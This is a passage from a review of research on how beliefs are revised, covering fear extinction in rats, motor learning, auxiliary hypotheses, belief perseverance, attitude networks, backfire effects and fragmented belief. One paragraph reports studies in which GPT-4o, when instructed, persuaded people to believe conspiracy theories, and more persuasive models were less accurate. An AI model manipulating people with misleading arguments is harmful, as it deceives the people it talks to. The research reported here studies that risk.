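After the abrupt change, the rat stops freezing because it believes the new cause is active, but its old memory is almost intact. The same formula explains why the fear returns with time. Just after the fifth tone, the prior odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of the new cause over the old one. A month later, when both sets of events are long past, the odds are less than 2 to 1, so the rat again gives weight to the old prediction. In the model, time alone can never make the old cause more probable than the new one, so recovery should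 always be partial. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that a few experiments appear to show complete recovery, which their theory cannot explain.

### Weakening a fear gradually

A gradual correction should therefore work better than an abrupt one. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this in rats that had heard a tone paired with a foot shock three times. The next day the rats heard the tone 24 more times. The standard group received no more shocks. The gradual group received shocks with the 1st, 3rd, 6th, 10th and 15th tones, so the shocks became rarer. A reverse group received the same number of shocks, but with the 1st, 6th, 10th, 13th and 15th tones, so the shocks became more frequent before they stopped. No group received a shock with the last nine tones.

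A month later, the gradual group froze for 22% of the time the tone was on, down from 30% at the end of extinction. Freezing rose from 24% to 28% in the standard group and from 27% to 34% in the reverse group. In a second experiment, the researchers gave rats two shocks without the tone after extinction and played the tone the next day. Freezing rose from 26% to only 32% in the gradual group, but from 13% to 54% in the standard group and from 23% to 56% in the reverse group.

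The reverse group shows that the order of the shocks mattered, not just their number. The second experiment is much more convincing than the first, in which the standard group's fear came back by only four percentage points, leaving little recovery to prevent. Gradual extinction also had a short-term drawback. In a 2021 *Corrigendum*, the researchers removed one rat they had included by mistake. The main result stood, but the new analysis showed that both groups that had received shocks during extinction froze more the next day than at the end of extinction, while the standard group did not.

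Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, made the shocks weaker instead of rarer. After training rats with a shock of 0.8 milliamps, they used 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps on successive days, then played the tone alone. Over six experiments, the 46 rats in the gradual groups later showed less spontaneous recovery than the 47 in the standard groups, by 0.89 standard deviations. Each experiment had only about eight rats per group, and several found a clear benefit in only one of two tests. Exposure to weak shocks was not enough, since rats that received the same weak shocks in a scrambled order did not benefit, and neither did rats that went straight to the weakest shock.

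Gradual extinction lost its advantage, and led to more recovery of fear than standard extinction, when the rats had learned the fear somewhere other than where extinction took place, or when three weeks passed before extinction began. The general theory can explain why the advantage disappeared, since a new place or a long gap is another reason to infer a new cause. The specific model that Kennedy and colleagues tested cannot, because in that model only surprises about the shock can start a new memory.

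Evidence from people is much weaker. *The effect of gradual extinction training* (Wang, Luck and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 2013 design with 108 people, using pictures instead of tones. The result was inconclusive because neither the gradual group nor the reverse group lost its fear during extinction. Wang and colleagues suspect that participants spotted the pattern of shocks and kept expecting the next one. Earlier results conflicted. One team found that gradual extinction reduced a startle response in a later test, but the groups already differed before that test. Another used chocolate mousse as the outcome and found that people relearned to expect it more slowly but wanted it just as much. A third found no benefit in three experiments with 339 people in total.

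### Reminders before a correction

The 2017 model was also meant to solve a puzzle about timing. Two influential studies, one of rats and one of people, had found that fear was much less likely to return if subjects met the frightening cue once, without a shock, between 10 minutes and an hour before extinction began. A gap of six hours gave no such benefit. In people, the benefit was still there a year later. The finding is puzzling because this single reminder differs from the first trial of ordinary extinction only in the length of the pause after it.

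Gershman and colleagues propose that the pause gives the animal time to think the experience over. In their model, the animal alternates between estimating which cause was responsible and adjusting that cause's prediction. Each adjustment makes the missing shock a little less surprising under the old cause, so on the next round the old cause looks more probable and the animal revises it further. A short pause allows three rounds. By the time extinction starts, the old cause explains the missing shock well enough that the animal attributes the rest of the training to it. After a very long pause, the prior makes a new cause more likely again.

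Gershman and colleagues built this explanation to fit results that were already known, and they chose the limit of three rounds because it matched the data best. The effect is also in dispute, since several laboratories have failed to reproduce it. The model may explain two of these failures. One team waited 29 days before the reminder instead of one day, and another used different boxes in different rooms for training and extinction. In the model, both changes make the old cause less probable. A clearer test would be to distract animals during the pause, which should remove the benefit if the model is right.

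The model also explains why stronger memories are harder to change. A drug that blocks protein production can weaken a fear in rats if researchers give it just after a reminder, but it works less well in rats that have had more training. In the model, a well-trained rat expects the shock more strongly, so it is more surprised when the shock doesn't come. It is then more likely to attribute the absence to a new cause and leave the old memory unchanged.

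A recent experiment on reward suggests that inference at the time of the correction can't be the whole explanation. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), mice learned that either of two tones would bring sugar half the time. For one group, the first tone then stopped bringing sugar, and the mice soon stopped licking in anticipation. When the sugar returned, they relearned within a few trials, so the memory had survived. Another group went through the same extinction for five days, then spent further days hearing only the second tone, which still brought sugar half the time. These mice relearned the first tone much more slowly than the second. On a latent-cause account, they should have kept the memory, because they had already attributed the missing sugar to a new situation.

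Jeong and colleagues propose that the mice store how often a reward came after the tone, rather than how often the tone led to a reward. The two can differ greatly. If every reward follows a tone but only one tone in ten brings a reward, the first figure is 100% and the second is 10%. The animal can work out what to expect from the tone by Bayes' rule:

P(reward, given tone) = P(tone, given reward) × P(reward) ÷ P(tone)

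When rewards stop, P(reward) falls to zero and the animal stops responding, but P(tone, given reward) does not change, because no rewards arrive to update it. Only a reward without the tone lowers it. On this view, ordinary extinction fails to erase the memory because it never presents the outcome without the cue. These experiments used rewards, so they don't directly contradict the results on fear, but they challenge the general claim that the cause an animal infers during extinction decides what happens to the old memory.

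### Changing a memory and changing which memory is used

Experiments on movement provide some of the best human evidence for inferred contexts. In *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021), people reached for a target while holding the handle of a robot that pushed their hand sideways, and they learned to push back. The robot then briefly pushed the other way until they had almost stopped compensating for the original force. Finally, it held the hand in a straight channel and measured how hard people pushed against the sides. They began pushing as if the original force had returned, a form of spontaneous recovery.

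In Heald and colleagues' model, a person has a memory for each inferred context and acts on an average of these memories, weighted by the probability of each context. This works like the gate in models of knowledge partitioning, except that the person has to infer the context instead of reading it from a label. Behaviour can therefore change in two ways. The person can revise a memory, which Heald and colleagues call proper learning, or can come to believe that a different context is active and use a different memory, which they call apparent learning.

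To distinguish the two, they brought back the original force for just two trials during the final phase. If people had kept a memory of that force, they should infer from the two trials that its context was back and go on compensating for some time. In the main rival model, a fast and a slow process adapt to errors whatever the context, and the effect of two trials should fade quickly. People went on compensating until the experiment ended. Only eight people took part in each version, but the context model fitted six of the eight better in both.

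A further experiment showed that people can revise more than one memory at once. Participants learned that one target location went with a push to the left and another with a push to the right. The researchers then sometimes paired a location with the wrong push. People revised their memory of a pairing most when both the location and the push matched it, least when neither did, and by an intermediate amount when only one did. A correction can therefore be shared between an old memory and a new one.

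The difference between gradual and abrupt change appears here too. When a force starts suddenly, the model creates a new memory, but when it builds up slowly, the model revises the memory of ordinary movement. This explains an earlier finding that people take longer to readjust after a force is removed if it was introduced gradually. Revising the old memory is desirable when the aim is to remove a fear, but the same process can damage a memory that is still useful. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (Shan, Sun and Duncker, 2025) builds this kind of inference into an artificial network to limit such damage.

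### From fear and movement to stated beliefs

None of these experiments was about a statement that someone could assert or deny. A later review by Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, *Contextual inference in learning and memory*, covers conditioning, memory for events, economic choices and movement, and mentions factual knowledge only in passing. *Structuring the World* credits theories of this type with explaining when memories for different contexts form and become active, but those memories come from a stream of sensation and movement. The closest practical use is in exposure therapy, where a person repeatedly meets something they fear without coming to harm, and the fear may later return. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* applies latent causes to this return of fear. Patients may also have stated beliefs about the danger, but the theory's main evidence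 still concerns fear responses.

The account fits naive theories fairly well. A child learns from everyday life that moving things are alive, then learns the biological definition years later in a classroom, from a teacher who uses new words. The different surroundings, long gap and large surprise all make the child more likely to form a new memory than to revise the old one. The old memory also keeps working outside school, where it is rarely tested. This would explain why both theories survive, but not why people favour the older one under time pressure, since the formula has no term for response time.

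The warehouse fire is harder for the theory to explain. The correction comes minutes after the original claim, in the same story and about the same event, and the theory treats events close together in time as likely to share a cause. Only the size of the surprise favours a separate memory. A rat that hears a tone without a shock has to work out whether the old rule has changed or a different one now applies, but the reader is told which claim has been withdrawn. This should make the inference much easier, yet the false claim still has some influence.

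It is also unclear what a gradual correction of a stated belief would involve. A teacher could lead a class from one theory to another through a series of small exceptions, or a newspaper could report growing doubts before it withdrew a claim. If people respond as the rats did, they should then revise the original belief and be less likely to return to it. But results in human fear conditioning are mixed, so the analogy may not hold. People look for patterns and explanations, and a series of small corrections may teach them to expect another reversal.

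### A correction that does not come to mind

A rival explanation is that the person stores the correction but does not retrieve it when needed. Theories of this kind are older than the latent-cause models. In Bouton's account of extinction, the animal has one memory of the shocks and another of their absence, and the two compete. Time or a change of place makes the memory of safety harder to retrieve, so the fear returns.

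Some memories that seem erased are only inaccessible. Rats that learned a fear and then immediately received a drug that blocks protein production later seemed to have forgotten the fear. But rats that received the drug again just before the test showed the fear, as Gershman and colleagues (2017) report. The drug had apparently become part of the setting in which the rats could retrieve the memory. There is also evidence that some memories do change. When extinction follows a reminder, connections in the animal's brain lose some of the receptors associated with the original fear learning.

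Gershman and colleagues think both processes occur. In their model the two are closely related, because inferring that an old cause is active amounts to retrieving its memory. The theories differ over what happens during correction. If retrieval is the only problem, the old memory stays as it was, and a gradual correction works by making the new one easier to retrieve. On the latent-cause account, a gradual correction changes the old memory itself. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which has happened, because an animal that has lost a memory may act the same way as one that can't retrieve it.

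Hupbach and colleagues had people learn one list of items and later a second. When people were reminded of the first list just before learning the second, they included many items from the second list when they later tried to recall the first. They did not include many items from the first list when recalling the second. Perhaps the reminder opened the first memory to revision and the new items became part of it. But other researchers reproduced the pattern with a model in which the reminder only links the new items to the setting of the first list, so that recalling the first list also brings the new items to mind.

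Retrieval failure explains the warehouse fire results better than a separate latent cause does. Participants can report the correction when asked for it, but a question about the explosions reminds them of the flammable liquids and not of the correction. Similarly, students who remembered the story of the general and the fortress did not think of it when they read about the tumour. If this explanation is right, a reminder of the correction should help most when it comes with the question it applies to.

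Retrieval is probably only part of the problem, because a correction that offers no other cause leaves a gap in the story. Something still caused the explosions, and the liquids are the only explanation the reader has. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the liquids as an explanation when the correction supplied a different cause for the fire.

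## Why central beliefs are harder to change, and by how much

Few readers of the warehouse story care what started the fire, and hardly anything else they believe depends on it. Core beliefs should be much harder to correct, and researchers have proposed four reasons. When evidence conflicts with a core belief, people may reject some other assumption instead. The belief's links to many others may make it harder to give up. People may also be very confident in it, or they may want to keep it.

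### Assumptions that take the blame

Evidence seldom tests one belief alone. After astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781, they found that its orbit did not quite match the one predicted by Newton's theory of gravity. But the prediction also assumed that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently gave up that assumption instead of Newton's theory and calculated that another planet could explain the irregularities. Astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and several astronomers reported seeing it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit without an extra planet.

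Philosophers call such supporting assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, used probability theory to show how blame should be divided between a core belief and an auxiliary. Suppose that a core belief *h* and an auxiliary *a* together rule out some observation, and the observation then occurs. They can't both be true. If every other combination makes the observation equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

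new P(h) = P(h) × (1 − P(a, given h)) ÷ (1 − P(h) × P(a, given h))

For example, suppose a chemist is 90% sure of a theory that most of her research depends on, and 60% sure that a new instrument works. Her confidence in the instrument doesn't depend on the theory. The instrument then shows a signal that would be impossible if the theory were true and the instrument worked.

| Combination | Probability before | Probability after |
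|---|---|---|
| Theory true, instrument sound | 0.54 | 0 |
| Theory true, instrument faulty | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Theory false, instrument sound | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Theory false, instrument faulty | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The signal rules out the top row. The probabilities in the other three rows add up to 0.46, so dividing each by 0.46 makes them add up to 1 again. The chemist's confidence in the theory falls from 90% to 78%, and in the instrument from 60% to 13%.

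The reason is clearer in odds. The signal multiplies the theory's odds by the probability that the instrument is faulty (0.4) and the instrument's odds by the probability that the theory is false (0.1). The belief that had better support to begin with therefore loses less, whether or not the chemist is fond of her theory.

If she repeats the measurement with the same instrument and sees the same signal, her beliefs shouldn't change, because she has already ruled out the only combination that forbids that signal. If a different instrument with its own 60% chance of being sound also showed the signal, her confidence in the theory would fall to 59%, and a third such instrument would lower it to 37%. If she had instead checked the original instrument first and been 95% sure that it worked, the first signal alone would have cut her confidence in the theory to 31%. Gershman concludes that anyone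 who wants to change a core belief should start with the auxiliaries that protect it.

Studies of stereotypes show a similar pattern. Gershman reports that people revise a stereotype more when the traits that contradict it are spread across many members of the group than when they are concentrated in a few. A single auxiliary hypothesis, that those few people are unusual, can explain the concentrated traits, but scattered ones need many separate explanations. Similarly, dismissing the readings of several instruments would require assuming that all of them are faulty.

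This protection depends on the strong assumption that, if the theory is true, a faulty instrument would produce this particular signal, though most faults might not. If only one in ten faults would, while a false theory would make the signal certain, the chemist's confidence in the theory should fall to 26%. A core belief is therefore safe only if its holder can replace the failed auxiliary with one that explains what happened.

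Gershman argues that people tend to come up with such replacements because they expect only a few explanations to be plausible and expect a good explanation to make the outcome nearly certain. Four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. Middle-school pupils who saw a heavy and a light block land together sometimes decided that the difference in landing time was too small to see, or that the blocks weighed the same. The evidence is mixed, however. One study found that people preferred causes that make their effects nearly certain but did not especially expect there to be few causes.

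### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People can keep a belief they formed only minutes ago even after learning that the evidence for it was false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates to distinguish real suicide notes from invented ones, a task unfamiliar to them. The researchers told each participant at random that she had succeeded or failed, then explained that the result had been fixed in advance. Participants' opinions of their own ability still reflected the false results.

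Psychologists use the term belief perseverance when people keep a conclusion they drew from a claim after the claim has been retracted. It differs from continued influence, in which people go on using the retracted claim itself. In 1980, Anderson, Lepper and Ross extended the research from impressions of a particular person to general theories, such as whether risk-takers make better firefighters.

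Siebert and Siebert (2023) used the firefighter scenario again with 366 people in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. Participants read about a study, illustrated by two cases, which suggested that risk-takers make better firefighters. Their average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that attitude to risk made no difference. When the researchers revealed that they had invented the study and the cases, the average fell only to 5.10, so the retraction undid about a third of the change.

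The usual explanation is that people try to make sense of what they read. Someone who reads that risk-takers make better firefighters may think of a reason, such as that rescues require quick, bold decisions. That reason doesn't depend on the study, so it still supports the belief after the study is retracted. Earlier experiments found more perseverance when researchers had people write down such explanations. Some perseverance is therefore reasonable, since an argument can be good even if a fake study prompted it. But a reader who has looked for reasons on only one side has a biased sample of the arguments.

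Giving people reasons for the other side helped. Siebert and Siebert gave different treatments to the 251 people whose opinions had persevered. Three arguments that cautious firefighters do better lowered average opinion from 5.40 to 3.87, slightly below that group's starting point of 3.99. Asking people to write their own counter-arguments was less effective (5.33 to 4.78), as was explaining the bias to them (5.32 to 4.73). Opinions in a control group hardly moved. The supplied arguments may not have erased the fake study's influence, because they might have moved opinion just as far in people who had never read it.

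A sufficiently explicit retraction can remove most of the effect of misinformation. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed people a video of a theft and then used leading questions to suggest false details, such as a red jacket that had really been grey. After an ordinary debriefing, some participants still gave the false answers a week later. When the debriefing named the false details and explained how such memory errors arise, the effect disappeared. In *Unringing the bell*, a study of false memories, 52% of participants believed that an invented event had happened to them. This fell to 7% just after a debriefing and was 8% three days later. In *Debriefing works*, most people who still remembered a fake news story a week after a debriefing no longer believed it. Little else in these people's lives depended on the jacket's colour or the invented event,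 so the results show how well a clear correction can work when a belief is peripheral.

### Links to other beliefs

To test whether links matter, psychologists represent a set of political attitudes as a network of points, with lines connecting attitudes that tend to go together. An attitude with many strong connections is central. Brandt and Sleegers (2021), in *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*, proposed that the connections are causal and that outside events can also alter the attitudes. If so, persuading someone to change one attitude should change its neighbours too. A central attitude should also be harder to change through persuasion, because its many neighbours are consistent with the old position.

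Change does seem to spread along the links between attitudes. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt used pilot data to predict which other attitudes would move after an experiment changed one of them, and by how much. They tested the predictions in two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each and concluded that networks can help to predict where change will spread. But Brandt's research, discussed in Grossmann's interview *How we connect our political beliefs*, suggests that attitudes that go together across society may not be connected in a particular person's mind, and that the person's own connections better predict how their opinions will change.

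The evidence is weaker for the prediction that more central attitudes resist change. In *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, Brandt and Vallabha (2023) tried to persuade 890 American conservatives in one experiment and about 1,300 liberals in each of two others. They used moral reframing, which argues for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. More central attitudes did not appear harder to change.

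Moral reframing presents the new position as a consequence of the reader's other beliefs, so it might have avoided the resistance it was meant to measure. The measure of centrality may also have hidden a real effect, because an attitude that is central in a network drawn from a whole population can be peripheral for a particular reader. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (2024) argues that researchers had not tested the main predictions about belief systems at the level of the individual. It describes four studies, with between 387 and 1,156 participants, that mapped each person's attitudes separately by asking how similar the attitudes were.

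Links to other beliefs can also make a belief less stable. Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, tracked beliefs about childhood vaccines and genetically modified food in a nationally representative sample. They estimated how these beliefs fitted with people's moral concerns and their impressions of what others thought. People with more conflict among these were more likely to change their beliefs later, and the changes tended to reduce the conflict. A belief with many links may therefore be stable only while it is consistent with the beliefs linked to it.

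### Confidence and beliefs about oneself

High confidence slows revision under Bayes' rule, and experiments suggest that confidence can build up quickly. Schröder, Czekalla and colleagues (2025), in *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs*, had 99 people estimate quantities such as the heights of buildings and the weights of animals. After each estimate, participants saw a score comparing them with 350 students. The researchers had rigged the scores so that 70% were better than the participant expected in one category and 70% were worse in another. Participants came back within about a day, and the researchers secretly swapped which category got the better scores. The beliefs people had formed about their abilities in the first session resisted the new feedback, and their growing confidence strengthened these beliefs.

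Some of this resistance was rational. Someone who has seen 20 scores should give the next one less weight than the first if they think their ability is fairly stable. But participants also learned in a way that favoured their initial expectations. People who had expected to do badly gave more weight to bad news, both when they formed the belief and when they had a chance to revise it, which a wish to think well of themselves cannot explain.

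People can also feel more confident than they themselves think is justified. *Updating false beliefs* (2022) proposes this "misplaced certainty" as a separate predictor of how little people revise their beliefs. Someone with misplaced certainty feels sure of a claim but admits that it is uncertain, or that most people would say it is. Bayes' rule can't justify that feeling, because the person knows the evidence doesn't support it.

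Clinical psychologists theorise that people protect beliefs about themselves by discounting unwelcome feedback as unreliable or treating it as an exception, a process they call cognitive immunisation. In earlier experiments, questioning the reliability of good feedback made people with depression revise their low expectations less, while stressing its value made them revise more.

In *No Evidence for the Involvement of Cognitive Immunisation in Updating Beliefs*, Kube and Glombiewski (2021) tested whether the same happens outside clinical groups. Participants took an emotional intelligence test. In two experiments (99 and 93 people) they received unexpectedly bad results, and in a third (118 people) unexpectedly good ones. Some then read that the test was reliable and predicted success at work, some read that it was unreliable and predicted nothing, and a control group read neither. In all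 three experiments, people changed their expectations in line with their results, but what they had read about the test made no difference.

This finding is also hard to reconcile with the account of auxiliary hypotheses. "The test is valid" is an auxiliary hypothesis, and people who accept that it is false should learn almost nothing about their ability from a poor score. Timing may explain the null result. Participants read about the test only after seeing their scores, so the belief may have already formed and then persisted, as in the experiments with suicide notes. Kube and Glombiewski also chose their sample size to detect a small to medium effect, so they could have missed a smaller one.

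### Beliefs that people want to keep

People can value a belief whether or not it is true. Fiedler, Habibnia and colleagues (2023), in *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation*, review theories in which people look for or interpret information in ways that protect a conclusion they like. Some beliefs support a flattering self-image. Others show loyalty to a group, and a person who gives them up could lose friends or standing. Legal scholars and psychologists call this second motive identity-protective cognition, and on some accounts people act on it quite deliberately.

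Identity is hard to separate from centrality because the two often occur together. In *What is central to political belief system networks?*, Brandt, Sibley and Osborne analysed seven waves of a representative survey in New Zealand and found that people's feelings about political groups and labels were more central than their positions on particular issues. If those feelings prove hard to change, the cause could be their links to other beliefs or their importance to the person's identity.

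Psychologists have traditionally explained such motives by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or of acting against one's own. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a project in which one of the classic demonstrations did not fully replicate. Nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories wrote in favour of something they opposed. The theory predicts that people who feel they chose to write will change their attitudes more, because they can't blame the experimenter. Attitudes did shift after writing, but the sense of choice did not have the predicted effect. The failure concerns one experimental method and leaves open whether people protect beliefs for other reasons.

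### How far people move

At the extreme, a correction could strengthen the belief it contradicts. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, reported this "backfire effect" after giving people mock news articles, some with a correction. One article quoted a claim that President Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among conservatives, 67% of those who saw the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 36% of those who didn't. They also found a backfire effect among conservatives on whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, but a correction about stem-cell research did not backfire among liberals.

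Later experiments showed that backfire was far from typical. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no correction that reliably backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were inconvenient for their own side. In 2021 Nyhan himself argued that backfire could not explain why political misperceptions last. Corrections usually work at first, but their effects often fade, and people keep hearing the false claims from politicians and the media.

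Ordinary arguments can move opinions too. O'Leary and Fletcher (2024), in *Thinking about Believing*, asked 155 students whether scientists should be able to edit human genes, then gave each a short passage arguing against their view. Students moved towards the opposing view whether they were asked to compare the passage with their beliefs or to comment on its grammar and composition. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). An earlier study they describe found that counter-evidence weakened both political and non-political beliefs, but the political ones changed less.

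Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because their believers can often explain away contrary evidence as part of the plot. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed such a theory. Participants described the theory in their own words, gave the evidence they found convincing and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The treatment group then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to argue against that evidence. The control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

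Belief fell by about 20% on average. In the two main experiments, it fell roughly 17 and 12 points more than in the control groups, or a little over 1 and about 0.8 standard deviations. About a quarter of the believers ended below the midpoint of the scale. The effect showed no clear sign of fading after two months and appeared even in people whose belief was deeply entrenched. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell, but by less.

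A 20% reduction leaves most of the belief in place. Someone who started at 80 would end at 64. If these ratings were probabilities, the odds would have fallen from 4:1 to about 1.8:1, close to the effect of the unexpected signal on the chemist's theory. However, the conversations were short, and the participants had held their theories for much longer.

Researchers ran follow-up experiments to find out why the conversations worked. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) varied the model's instructions and found that the effect vanished when the model had to argue without facts or evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about as well for them as for the others,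 so people were not deferring to a machine they thought was neutral. The method resembles Gershman's advice, since the model can answer each supporting claim a particular believer relies on, whereas the writer of a general fact-check has to guess which claims those are.

The same technique can mislead people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When instructed to argue for the theory, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracies. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational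 AI*, studied nearly 77,000 people and found that methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate. People in these studies responded to what looked like evidence but couldn't always tell whether it was true.

### Telling reasoning from motive

These results count against the idea that people hold conspiracy theories purely to satisfy psychological needs, because arguments and evidence would make little difference to such beliefs. The results don't show that the remaining belief is rational. A person might keep it because they have good reasons to doubt the model, or because they would hate to have been wrong for ten years.

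People can react in opposite ways to the same evidence without being motivated to protect their beliefs. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of their original position. Psychologists long took this as a clear case of bias, but Gershman describes a later analysis in which perfect Bayesians do the same. Someone who already suspects that researchers distort their findings can become more suspicious after reading a study that contradicts their view, and therefore discount it.

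A better approach is to find cases where a motive would produce a different result from reasoning alone. Ross and colleagues had observers watch participants receive false results and then learn that the results were false. The observers' impressions of the participants also persisted, although the observers' own self-image was not at stake. Participants who had been told they failed kept their low opinion of themselves, even though a desire for self-esteem would have led them to drop it at once.

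A study by Eil and Rao, which Gershman discusses, gives stronger evidence for motive. Eil and Rao asked people to guess how they ranked against others in intelligence and attractiveness, then told them whether they ranked above or below another participant chosen at random. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely when the news was good and gave too little weight to bad news. Gershman points out that participants might have doubted the source of the bad news, for instance by deciding whoever rated their looks was unusually harsh. This explanation is less convincing for an intelligence test. It also doesn't explain why people who thought they ranked near the bottom would pay to avoid learning their true rank, since someone who cared only about having accurate beliefs would have no reason to do so.

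Researchers can also control the auxiliary directly. In an experiment that Gershman and colleagues published in 2018, people played prospectors choosing between two mines that yielded gold or rocks. In one condition, they knew that a tycoon sometimes replaced a mine's contents with gold. Rocks could come only from the mine itself, so a Bayesian should learn more from rocks than from gold. In another condition, a bandit sometimes replaced the contents with rocks, so gold was more informative. People learned more from rocks in the tycoon condition than in the bandit condition, as the account predicts. But across both conditions, they learned more from good outcomes than a Bayesian with no initial optimism would have. People can therefore reason about what caused an outcome and still favour good news, although the remaining optimism could come from expectations they brought to the experiment.

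That last possibility shows how hard it is to rule out a Bayesian explanation. If researchers can choose which prior beliefs to attribute to a person after seeing the results, they can justify almost any response. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* argues that a decisive test must fix the priors and the method of inference in advance. Gershman accepts that a model is testable only if researchers measure or impose its assumptions independently. In existing tests of this sort, people used both their prior beliefs and the new evidence, but sometimes gave too much weight to one or the other. When Gershman wrote, nobody had systematically tested the account of auxiliary hypotheses this way.

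Such a test could begin by asking people how confident they are in a core belief, how much they trust a source, and how likely each result would be if the belief were true or false. They would answer before learning which side the result favoured, so that they could not adjust their trust in the source to suit it. The researchers would then give a random half a welcome result and the other half an equally strong unwelcome one. If both groups changed their confidence too little, that would suggest people are generally slow to revise their beliefs. If only the group given the unwelcome result did so, the most likely explanation would be that they wanted to keep the belief.

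## Whether the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments

People can also keep a false belief without protecting it, because they never notice that it conflicts with something else they believe. The philosopher David Lewis described an example from his own beliefs in *Logic for equivocators* (1982). He had once believed that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

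Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, adds to the story by describing how Lewis acts. If someone on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points across the street. If someone asks him on the train, he points along the tracks. When he walks between the street and the tracks, he sets off at right angles to the one he is leaving, as if the two were parallel.

A single consistent web of belief cannot describe Lewis. Suppose for simplicity that the street and the railway each run either east–west or north–south, which gives four possible layouts. His beliefs about their directions rule out all but one, and his belief that they are parallel rules out that one too. Removing any one of the three beliefs would make the web consistent, but would leave some of his behaviour unexplained. Without the belief about the railway, for example, we can't explain why he points along the tracks. He also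 can't be changing his mind between the street and the station, because he learns nothing on the way that would give him a reason to.

Allowing contradictions into the web of beliefs doesn't help much. Egan points out that it is unclear how anyone would act on the belief that a town has an impossible shape. In each place, Lewis behaves like someone with an ordinary layout in mind, but the layout differs from one place to another. He doesn't choose directions at random or study strange geometries.

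Lewis concluded that his beliefs came in fragments, each consistent. A person's body of beliefs, he wrote, appears "now as one consistent corpus, now as another". The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had called belief a map by which we steer. On Lewis's view, a person has several maps and steers by different ones at different times.

| Where Lewis is | Street runs | Railway runs | He points north |
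|---|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | East–west | East–west | Across the street |
| On the train | North–south | North–south | Along the tracks |

### Fragments as a description

Egan and the philosophers Robert Stalnaker, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo use fragments to describe which information guides which action. They take no position on how the mind stores that information.

Describing beliefs as fragmented is useful even when a person's beliefs don't contradict each other. A friend of Egan's was watching a film on television when the power went out during a thunderstorm, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity and that a power cut affects the whole house. In a theory like AGM, the friend already believed that the computer wouldn't work, because that follows from the other beliefs, so the trip upstairs makes no sense. It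 does make sense if the friend was acting on only some of those beliefs.

The wording of a question can also affect whether someone can use what they know. Egan describes a woman, Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. Both questions require the same information, but she can use it only to answer the second.

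A theorist can't always sort fragments by time and place. Stalnaker imagined a chess player who plays shrewdly but can't put good strategy into words. In Egan's version, the player gives classmates terrible advice while winning his own game. Egan therefore pairs each fragment with the kinds of behaviour it guides in particular circumstances. Elga and Rayo, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, build a theory of decision-making on a similar idea, where a person has a different set of probabilities for each condition in which they might have to choose. The person doesn't need to know everything that follows from their beliefs, but obvious logical facts become available in batches as their attention shifts.

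Fragments don't explain every failure to draw a conclusion. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2004 that a bad chess player can consider both the rules and the position and still choose the worse move. The player has considered all the information but failed to work out what follows from it.

To describe how beliefs change, a theorist also has to specify which evidence affects which fragment. Egan notes that if every fragment took in all new information, the fragments would grow more and more alike. Lucille must have learned Gretl's name in some fragments and not in others. But this version of the theory doesn't predict which ones, so the theorist has to find out by watching what Lucille does.

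### Fragments as separate stores

Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue in *The Fragmentation of Belief* that the mind literally keeps information in separate stores, and normally consults and updates one at a time. In their view, the mind removes contradictions within a store, but beliefs in different stores can still contradict each other, and several stores can hold copies of the same belief.

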